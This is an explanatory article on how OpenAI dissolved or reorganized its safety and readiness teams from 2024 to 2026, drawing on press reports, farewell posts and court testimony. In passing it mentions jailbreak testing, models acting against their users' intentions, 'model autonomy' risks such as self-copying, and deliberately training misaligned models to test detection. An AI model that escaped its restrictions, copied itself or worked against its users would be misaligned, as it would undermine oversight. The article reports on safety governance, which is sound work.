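# Disbanding and Reorganization of Safety and Readiness Teams at Frontier AI Labs Since 2024

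## How frontier labs organized safety work, and the losses of early 2024

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These labs employ people who study how the models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some work on dangers from systems nobody has built yet, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work.

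Since 2024, several labs have dissolved such teams, merged them into other departments or replaced their leaders. The best-documented cases are at OpenAI, which disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. OpenAI and other labs made more changes up to the autumn of 2026. Much of the dispute about these changes is over whether safety research without a delivery date can continue inside teams whose goals and deadlines depend on product launches.

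### Three kinds of safety work

"Safety" inside a lab covers several jobs, and a company can expand one of them while it shrinks another.

Exploratory safety research studies risks or methods with no set product use or delivery date. It produces papers, experiments and training methods, mostly for other researchers, including those at rival companies. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Researchers can study this setup now as a stand-in for people overseeing systems smarter than themselves, which may one day be necessary. No launch depended on the paper. Such work does sometimes reach products. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, noted that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from people working on AGI safety. But it is very hard to predict which projects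 will prove useful, or when.

Release testing means the safety checks that a lab runs on a model before launching it. Testers measure what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and executives use the results to decide on the launch. The public sees the results in a system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a typical range of topics, including forbidden content, attempts to trick the model out of its restrictions ("jailbreaks"), false statements, mental health conversations, bias, signs that the model acts against its users' intentions, and help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) on an automated search for jailbreaks alone. Release testing closely follows the launch calendar. The GPT-5.6 card is dated 9 July 2026, and the card for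 the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out eight weeks later. The law now requires part of this reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the model reports that the company prepares under Californian and European rules, alongside its system cards.

Policy and readiness advisers work out how a company, or the world, should handle increasingly capable AI, and write forecasts, memos and proposals for executives, board members and lawmakers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, described one such proposal to Goldman. Under it, companies would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and voluntarily commit to certain responses if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and legislators could then use those commitments as a template. Such advice may address whether a company should launch a model at all, but the company can launch the model without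 it.

Teams rarely match these divisions exactly. According to McKay's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI in late 2023 had a Safety Systems team for the misuse of current models and a Superalignment team for future ones. Its Preparedness team fell between the two, since it tested models before release but also forecast how risks would develop and looked for dangers nobody had yet identified. Breaking up such a team affects both release testing and exploratory work.

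### What the managers above a team control

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers who set its goals, approve its hiring and fix its budget. For AI researchers, the most important part of the budget is often computing power ("compute"), since experiments on large models need time on thousands of chips that product teams also want. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI executives reassessed each team's compute every quarter. Between these reviews, a researcher with a new idea could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but senior managers could refuse.

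A manager can also raise a team's objection to a launch with the people who decide, or let it drop, so a change of manager can matter even when every member of the team keeps the same job.

Labs can also influence safety work through publication review, a company's check on what its researchers may publish. In outline, reviewers check a draft for trade secrets, security hazards and legal or reputational trouble, then clear it, ask for changes or hold it back. Some reasons for holding material back are ordinary. OpenAI, for instance, reserves the right to shorten its published test results to protect intellectual property or safety. But exploratory researchers have little besides publications to show for their work, so it matters a good deal to them who reviews their drafts. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained "increasing" influence over what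 was fit to publish, and he described a "chilling effect" on people writing about the risks of AGI. This is one former employee's account, and Goldman's article names no paper that OpenAI stopped.

### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written policy for measuring catastrophic risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs before release. The basic design, set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without human help. Testers rate the model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, a model reaches medium if it meaningfully helps experts. It reaches high if, among other things, someone who has taken an introductory university course could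 build a known threat with its help.

Testers score each model first without safeguards, using prompts and extra training to bring out the worst it can do, and then with safeguards on. OpenAI may launch a model only if it scores medium or below on the second test, and may continue developing it only if it scores high or below.

OpenAI used a hypothetical case to show how its safety process would work. The Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model scores high on persuasion and includes the evidence in its monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, accepts the finding, which blocks the launch until safeguards lower the score to medium. The team consults its colleagues and proposes safeguards. The advisory group agrees, the company's leadership approves, and the board of directors, which could overrule the decision, lets it stand.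 The team keeps testing, and an outside auditor checks the result before the model launches.

Safety staff in this design can raise objections but have little other power. The advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the leadership appoints the group's members, funds the safeguards, accepts any remaining risk, and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Only the board and its safety committee can reverse the leadership's decisions. The executive who considers an objection to a launch is therefore also responsible for the company's products.

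The rules can still restrict OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The framework then required safeguards even for use inside OpenAI, and the company paused noncompliant internal work with the model. By then, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company would revise the framework again.

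### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on the alignment of superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than any human to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

In the founding post, OpenAI explained why existing methods would not be enough. Developers relied on human feedback, training models toward the answers people preferred, but people could not reliably judge a system far more capable than themselves. The team therefore set out to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human and run it on vast amounts of compute. To get there, it planned to use AI to help evaluate other AI, to search automatically for bad behavior and for its traces inside a model, and to train misaligned models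 on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. OpenAI described this work, which was exploratory, as an addition to its safety work on current products such as ChatGPT.

The company also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. The 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, so the promised compute would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI did not expressly reserve the compute for the new team, and it expected many teams to work on the problem.

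About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or next to nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

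Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the team's compute shortage. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever voting in favor, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage then grew worse because the team had lost the one member with enough standing in the company to argue for its compute. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start. If so, the shortage looks less like a result of the boardroom fight than like what happens to any research group that competes with products for chips. The two accounts are compatible, since the shortage could have existed from the start and worsened after Sutskever left.

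Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In his statement, reported by Fortune (2024), he praised OpenAI's leaders, said he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. He made no complaint about safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* cited press reports that he left over a disagreement with Altman about the pace of AI development.

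Leike resigned the same week. In posts on X on 17 May, he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

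These posts were partly a protest on behalf of long-term research, which is how people often cite them, but they covered more than that. The neglected subjects that Silicon Republic quoted from them include security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society, along with alignment. Leike wanted more effort on getting ready for "the next generations of models", and much of that work would count as release testing.

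Altman answered that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", according to 10News. The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer reply. They conceded that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They also wanted safety work to "match the stakes of each new model", with rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing the models then in development. That seems a fair reading of the emphasis, though they did not give up on longer-term work. In a copy of their post titled *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they promised to continue safety research on "different timescales" and said it would be acceptable for safety standards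 to delay a release. They did not say how much compute the longer timescales would get.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), the company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping a standalone team. It made John Schulman, another co-founder, scientific lead for alignment. Less than two weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of the board, with 90 days to review the company's safety practices and make recommendations. The committee gave directors a closer view of safety decisions but could not do the work of a research team.

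Most of the people who described these events to Kahn did so anonymously, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the vested equity of former staff who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until it did, anyone who spoke openly risked losing a large part of their pay, so the small number of named critics from this period is weak evidence that others were content.

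### Dispersal, merger and change of leader

Press reports use "disbanding" for quite different events. OpenAI dispersed Superalignment, ending the team and sending its members to several others. It did the same in early 2026 with its Mission Alignment team, whose seven employees moved elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The research can continue after a dispersal. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment members had joined teams that let them work on similar projects. But these people no longer share a budget or goals, and no manager is responsible for defending their common agenda when compute is allocated. Schulman's appointment reduced this problem for alignment while he stayed.

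In a merger, a company places a whole safety team under the head of another function, such as research. The members can keep working together, but a different person decides what they should work on and represents them to the company's leadership.

A team can survive a change of leader and keep its place in the company. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, was running OpenAI's Preparedness team when he submitted *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to a US Senate forum. In July 2024, seven months after publishing the framework that depended on the team's work, OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning. The team lost continuity with the departure of its first head, but OpenAI did not dissolve it. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* still gives a Head of Preparedness a role in proposing changes to its rules.

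A headline's accuracy can depend on this distinction. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, and the company replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The departures by August 2024

OpenAI reorganized its long-term safety groups in 2024, and people in those groups were also leaving the company. In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman he estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight people who had left, including Schulman, who had been scientific lead for alignment for about three months.

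The figure is rough because Kokotajlo had left in April and was counting from outside for the later months, and because the total depends on whom one counts as working on AGI safety. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members in May, which suggests that his 30 covered a fairly narrow group. The named departures are still strong evidence of a heavy loss.

The motives are less clear. Kokotajlo had resigned because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. He suspected that others felt much the same, though he told Goldman that he could not speak for all of them, and he described the exits as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up." Schulman gave a different account when he left for Anthropic in August. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving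 because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

OpenAI did not give its own count in its reply to Goldman. A spokesperson said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the technology was crucial. The prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that the safety community exaggerated the threat from AGI, which they took to be decades away. On that view, it was roughly right for a company to move people from work on hypothetical systems to work on the models it was selling.

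## October 2024: OpenAI dissolves its AGI Readiness team

After breaking up Superalignment in May 2024, OpenAI still had the AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, to tell its leaders how well prepared the company was for AGI. On 23 October, Brundage announced in a Substack post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (2024), that he would leave that Friday and that OpenAI would split up the team. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked closely with him, resigned before the end of the year and published her farewell message.

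Most of what outsiders know about the team's end comes from these two people. OpenAI gave no reason for the decision, as heise online noted in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

### What the team did

Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on its policy team, and later became head of policy research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. The teams he led started OpenAI's external red-teaming program, in which people from outside the company try to make a model misbehave before it launches, and led the work on the first several system cards. They also published research on the social effects of language models, the regulation of frontier labs, and compute governance, which means making AI policy by controlling chips.

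By 2024, Brundage's job had narrowed from developing safety tests and studying AI governance in general to working only on a possible superhuman AGI, according to Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready to handle increasingly powerful systems. He also studied whether the rest of the world was ready to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. Brundage thought the term "AGI" was misleading because it suggests a single threshold. His team was working on a scale of levels instead, and he hoped to publish a paper on it.

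Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models, and then moved into policy research. She had previously led a team called Policy Frontiers, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Her research topics included tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents that act on their own, and the possibility that digital minds could be sentient. She later testified in court that the readiness team also worried about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control most of the world's AI capability, as Piedmont Exedra reported in 2026.

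Some of this fed into release testing, but much of it, such as the research on digital sentience, had no obvious product use.

### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage called the position "essentially my dream job" and said leaving had not been an easy decision. He had come to think he could influence AI more from outside the industry.

Part of the problem was that he had no time for several research topics he thought important, and it had become hard to publish on all of them. He attributed the difficulty to OpenAI's prominence, since people now reviewed whatever the company put out "from so many different angles". He had not always agreed with OpenAI's stance on publication review, but he thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. Still, he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much." He did not mention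 any paper that the company had blocked, so his complaint is milder than Kokotajlo's about a "chilling effect".

Brundage also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. It is difficult to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and he thought the public was right to be suspicious of policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He believed that AI was improving very quickly and wanted to persuade policymakers to act with more urgency, but people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from industry. He accepted that he would lose some access to information about the most advanced systems, but thought that enough was public to make the argument.

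Finally, he felt that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps in OpenAI's own readiness, and he thought he could do more to help the world prepare from outside the company. He could not say which of these reasons mattered most.

OpenAI offered Brundage funding, API credits and early access to models for his new work, and assured him that it would not review his publications in return. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

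### "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready"

In the post's most widely quoted line, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. This sounded like a disclosure because it came from the company's own adviser on the subject. Quartz and heise online both reported it without the next sentence, in which Brundage said he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial.

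He also distinguished between being ready now and being on track to be ready when it matters, since a lab could be unprepared for systems that do not yet exist and still be preparing fast enough. He thought that whether OpenAI was on track depended on how its safety and security culture developed, on regulation, and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction" but did not say that the company was on track, and he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

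Brundage still thought that, in many or most cases, people should work at OpenAI, and he described a job there as one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do. He thought safety and security work was especially valuable, but he also recommended jobs in product and capabilities research to people who would use their influence to make the technology safer. In his message to colleagues, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024) printed in full, he wrote that staff nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. He said they had an obligation to speak up, and warned that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if it gave in to groupthink.

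Brundage thought that people could do some kinds of policy research better outside OpenAI, and that this was probably true more often of policy research than of safety and security work. He still wanted some people inside the company to push for good policy positions. He therefore did not think OpenAI had to keep all the work of the team he led in-house, but he did not say the company should close the team.

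### Where the people and projects were to go

According to Brundage, the Economic Research team would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Pamela Mishkin led the team, which had been part of AGI Readiness until recently. Brundage was also working with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. The rest of the staff would move to other teams, which Brundage did not name.

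Campbell later testified that members of the team could look for other jobs within OpenAI but that about half of them left instead, Business Insider reported in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026). Press accounts of her testimony do not give the team's size, so the number who left is unknown. If she was right, OpenAI lost much of the team's experience as well as its structure, which the October announcement did not reveal.

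### Campbell's farewell message

Campbell announced her resignation on Slack and then posted the message on her Substack. She wrote that after Brundage's departure and the dissolution of the team, she believed she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI more effectively outside OpenAI. Brundage had said something similar about himself, but Campbell also described losing a place to work. She was glad that the company had supported "the neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" that becomes important to anyone who takes the possibility of transformative AI seriously. She wrote that it broke her heart a little that she could not see a place to continue it internally.

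This is the most direct first-hand statement that the work no longer had a place at OpenAI, though Campbell wrote about a place for herself and did not say that every project had ended. Her account fits the way OpenAI divided the team. The chief economist was the obvious new manager for economic research, but research on digital sentience had no obvious manager. A researcher who moved to another team would presumably have had to persuade a new manager that the subject was worth her time.

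Campbell also wrote that she was unsettled by some of the changes over roughly the past year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. She did not say which changes she meant, but her parting advice gives some idea of her worries. She reminded her colleagues that their mission was not simply to "build AGI", and asked them to take seriously that the current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems that could arrive within the decade. She also urged them to say true things even when inconvenient, and to treat what they were building as more than "just another tech product".

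She was much more explicit about products in May 2026, when she testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Campbell told the court that OpenAI had been very focused on research when she joined and that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She also said that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without the kind of work her team had done, Piedmont Exedra reported.

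OpenAI's lawyers pressed her on whether the commercial business was necessary. According to TechCrunch, she accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of funding, but added that building a superintelligent model without proper safety measures would not fit the mission of the organization she had joined. She also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

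Campbell testified about eighteen months after she left, as a witness for the side suing her former employer, so her testimony deserves somewhat less weight than her message as a guide to what she thought in 2024. But she was under oath, and her testimony agrees with the message where the two overlap. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI on the statute of limitations and Musk said he would appeal, so the verdict does not help decide the matter.

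### OpenAI's response, and the company in October 2024

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry, was grateful for his contributions and was excited to learn from his work. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024), a CNBC report, quoted the statement at length, and Quartz received the same statement. Neither outlet quoted OpenAI on why it was ending the team or who would now advise the board on AGI readiness.

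The company was changing quickly at the time. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, its research chief, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, had all announced on the same day in September that they were leaving. In early October, OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round that valued it at $157 billion, and arranged a $4 billion line of credit. It needed the money because, according to NBC DFW, it was expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion.

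OpenAI had also grown from some 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700, according to Obsolete, so most of the staff had arrived in the past year. Obsolete also checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI when the papers came out were still there. Obsolete conceded that five years is a very long time at a startup.

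At the same time, OpenAI's leaders were discussing a plan to turn the company, which a nonprofit controlled, into a for-profit business. They carried out a version of this plan in 2025, when OpenAI converted to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) recounted.

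In September, OpenAI had announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. This gave directors a stronger formal role in safety shortly before OpenAI dissolved the team that advised them on readiness.

### Did product pressure end the team?

Many news reports concluded from these facts that OpenAI had dissolved the team because of commercial priorities. Techyes (2024) suggested that Brundage's exit might reflect a cultural divide, because people who had joined OpenAI to do research now worked in an "increasingly product-driven environment". PC Gamer put "shifting corporate priorities" in its headline. Meyer called the team's dissolution a further sign of OpenAI's shifting focus on safety.

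Some outlets went further and attributed the explanation to Brundage. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* (2024) reported that he had serious concerns about the closure of the team, but he described the new arrangements in two neutral sentences and did not criticize them. heise online wrote that he was mainly opposing OpenAI's efforts to become profit-oriented, but Brundage did not give the restructuring as a reason. He did write that companies and governments will not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, and that competition encourages them to cut corners, but he added that he was not referring specifically to OpenAI.

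The two farewells support the narrower conclusion that Brundage could not do or publish all the research he wanted to while he worked at a prominent company, and that Campbell could not find a place for hers once the team was gone. Neither wrote that a product team had taken the group's budget, that managers had told them to work on launches, or that the group had been refused computing power as Superalignment had. Campbell's testimony about a growing focus on products provides some background, but the reports do not include any statement from her about who decided to close the team or why.

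Brundage may have been holding back. Altman and several others at OpenAI commented on drafts of his post, although he stated that the views were his own. Obsolete suggested that he might have held back criticism because a departing safety expert who denounces the company may deter other careful people from working there, which would do harm if its culture could still improve. His emphasis on culture and on the importance of the people inside OpenAI is consistent with that motive. Obsolete also quoted a commenter who argued that someone who has "finished" advising executives on a changing subject has probably concluded that they are not listening. It noted that when OpenAI first created a for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage said its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him, though he had come to accept the change. This speculation is reasonable, but Obsolete acknowledged that Brundage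 might simply have had few complaints.

Meyer offered a more ordinary explanation. Early employees of fast-growing technology companies often lose parts of their jobs to senior people who arrive later, which Silicon Valley calls "getting layered". Some of Brundage's work on near-term policy had passed to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, two executives with backgrounds in government and politics, and his economics group was now going to Chatterji. Meyer thought this further loss might have prompted Brundage to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment, and nothing in his post confirms this explanation. If it is right, he left because of who controlled policy work inside OpenAI, and commercial pressure was at most a background factor.

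Brundage announced his resignation and the end of the team at the same time, so it is also unclear which led to the other. Futurism wrote that his resignation led OpenAI to dissolve the team, which is possible, but Brundage did not say so. His remark that Economic Research had been part of the team "until recently" suggests that OpenAI had started to reorganize before the announcement, and Achiam was already building Mission Alignment. But so many people had read drafts of the post that OpenAI's leaders must have known about his plans for some time, and they could have begun moving staff because he was leaving. He and the company might also have decided both together.

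Whichever came first, OpenAI could have appointed a new head and kept the team, as it had kept Preparedness after moving Mądry that July. But OpenAI needed Preparedness to test its releases, while no launch depended on the AGI Readiness team. So it is plausible that product release needs influenced which team survived, even if nobody at OpenAI intended to close AGI Readiness for commercial reasons.

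## What became of the AGI Readiness team's projects, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI kept the AGI Readiness team's economists together and spread the other members across the company. The economists have published regularly since then, so their work before and after the move is fairly easy to compare. The other projects are much harder to follow because the team did a lot of its work as private advice to executives and the board, which would leave no public trace even if it had continued. The lack of a later paper on a subject therefore does not show that OpenAI stopped working on it.

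### Economic research under the chief economist

An OpenAI job advert for a *Researcher, Economic Impacts* gives some idea of what the company first wanted from its economists. The advert is undated but probably predates the move, because the job was on the Policy Research team, which Brundage led before AGI Readiness. It described AGI as "a potential source of economic disruption". The researcher would forecast AI's effects on the world, run experiments on matters such as job satisfaction and the loss of skills, and assess policies to limit the harm. The researcher would also study how the speed, order and pricing of AI deployment could reduce the risk of inequality and concentrated power, which could have led to advice to delay a product.

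OpenAI named Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University economist, as its first chief economist on 22 October 2024, the day before Brundage's announcement. OpenAI (2024) said he would lead research on AI's economic impacts and help ensure that the benefits spread widely. A second undated advert, OpenAI's *Economist*, describes a job on the Economic Research team using large datasets to study productivity, wages, employment and skills, and drawing lessons for OpenAI's policy and product work. The topics still include forecasting, but the duties no longer include limiting harm or studying how to time and price launches. The advert is weak evidence because one junior post need not cover everything a team does, but the team's publications have a similar emphasis.

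In July 2025 Chatterji's team published a first note on how ChatGPT had raised productivity. OpenAI (2025) introduced it with figures on time saved, such as nearly six hours a week for teachers. The company also wrote that technological change makes some jobs disappear, that AI would probably bring bigger and faster changes than earlier technologies, and that "we need to be honest about this fact". It announced that Chatterji would spend a year studying AI's effects on productivity and jobs with outside economists Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute.

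The team's best-known work, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, came out that September. It traced the product's growth from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Automated tools sorted 1.5 million conversations by purpose, so no researcher had to read them. About 30% of consumer use was for work. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, and asked the model to complete a task, such as drafting a text, in 40%. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

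This was serious research, written with the Harvard economist David Deming, and only someone with access to OpenAI's records could have done it. But it answers a different question from the ones in the old advert, since a record of how people use ChatGPT cannot show who lost work because of it. OpenAI's presentation was also much more promotional than the findings required. *How people are using ChatGPT* presented the results as evidence of economic value and as support for the company's belief that access to AI should be a basic right.

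Another OpenAI project from the same autumn, by a different group, was closer to the old forecasting aim. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without being told which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Such tests of ability can give earlier warning of AI's effects than data on adoption and use, which the paper called "lagging indicators" because they show those effects only after they have begun. It cited the ChatGPT study as an example of such data.

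GDPval's first author, Tejal Patwardhan, was OpenAI's evaluations lead, according to BusinessGhana's reprint of a TechCrunch story, *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GDPval shares no authors with the ChatGPT study, although its acknowledgments thank Chatterji and Tom Cunningham, an economist on Chatterji's team. So GDPval did not come from the old readiness group, but it is the sort of measurement that Brundage wanted more of when he left. He had written that tests of AI capabilities, and projections from them, would be critical for persuading policymakers to act.

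### Tom Cunningham's departure

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the ChatGPT study appeared. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarized Wired's December report on the reasons. In an internal farewell message, Cunningham wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Wired's sources said at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. They also said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

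Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to these concerns in a Slack message to staff after Cunningham left. He denied wanting to avoid hard subjects, but wrote that OpenAI was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, and so was "expected to take agency for the outcomes." Landymore reported in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Kwon also wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research on such subjects.

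OpenAI denied suppressing research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. He said the team's rigorous analysis helped people understand where benefits were emerging and where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise".

The charge and the reply are partly about different things, since a team can publish more while choosing its subjects more carefully. Kwon's message gives Cunningham's complaint some support. A company can reasonably offer remedies for problems it helps to cause, but if researchers need a remedy before they can publish a finding, findings without an obvious remedy will come out late or never. Findings of large job losses could easily be among them. Kwon did not state such a rule in the passages the press quoted.

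The team reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to DigiconAsia, which also drew on Wired. Lehane directs OpenAI's lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules. Research that makes AI look good for the economy would clearly help him in that job. DigiconAsia also wrote that, according to Wired's anonymous sources, OpenAI had cut back on studies like its 2023 paper on which sectors were vulnerable to AI.

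Even so, the evidence for suppression is incomplete. Only a few quoted words of Cunningham's message are public, and reporters have not identified a paper that managers stopped. He also may not have been on the readiness team. He lists a move from OpenAI's data science group to Economic Research in 2024, which could have happened before or after the economists left Brundage's group. His complaint is therefore good evidence about the economic research team in 2025, but weak evidence about whether it had more freedom under Brundage, who had also found it hard to publish everything he wanted.

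### The economists' work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI took several steps to give outside researchers data that could support unwelcome conclusions, which it probably would not have done if it had turned the team entirely into an advocacy arm. In February it launched OpenAI Signals, a public collection of data on the use of its products. An October release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), covered 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and the company invited researchers to match the data to other economic indicators. An economist could, for instance, check whether employment had fallen in the occupations where people used ChatGPT most. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) still lists Cunningham in its credits more than a year after he left.

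OpenAI also set up a program for outside economists who want to work with its tools and data. According to OpenAI (2026), projects are chosen partly for their fit with the program's priorities, have fixed milestones, and go through review. The participants are therefore more independent than employees but less independent than economists who use only public data.

Most of the team's own reports are about adoption. OpenAI's *Research and analysis* says the reports are meant to help people understand "how AI is being adopted in practice". In June, the company reported that people were using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks. In December, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier, and that use had grown faster where models had improved more on GDPval.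 These findings address real economic questions, but they would also be useful to a sales department.

At a European Central Bank forum in mid-2026, Chatterji said that the mass job losses people had feared had not happened and gave software development as an example, according to 杨's Chinese-language report, *AI会带来失业？*. He also warned against both pessimism and blind optimism.

In October 2026, OpenAI staff members Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski asked in *The future of the firm* whether AI would widen pay gaps and leave workers with less control over their jobs. The essay appeared on OpenAI's website, but they stated that the views were their own and not the company's. Mokski also co-wrote the December report on business demand.

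The emphasis of the economists' work shifted from forecasting and limiting harm toward measuring adoption and productivity. It is uncertain how much of this shift was due to the move. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and economists with access to the usage records would have wanted to study them anyway.

### The policy projects

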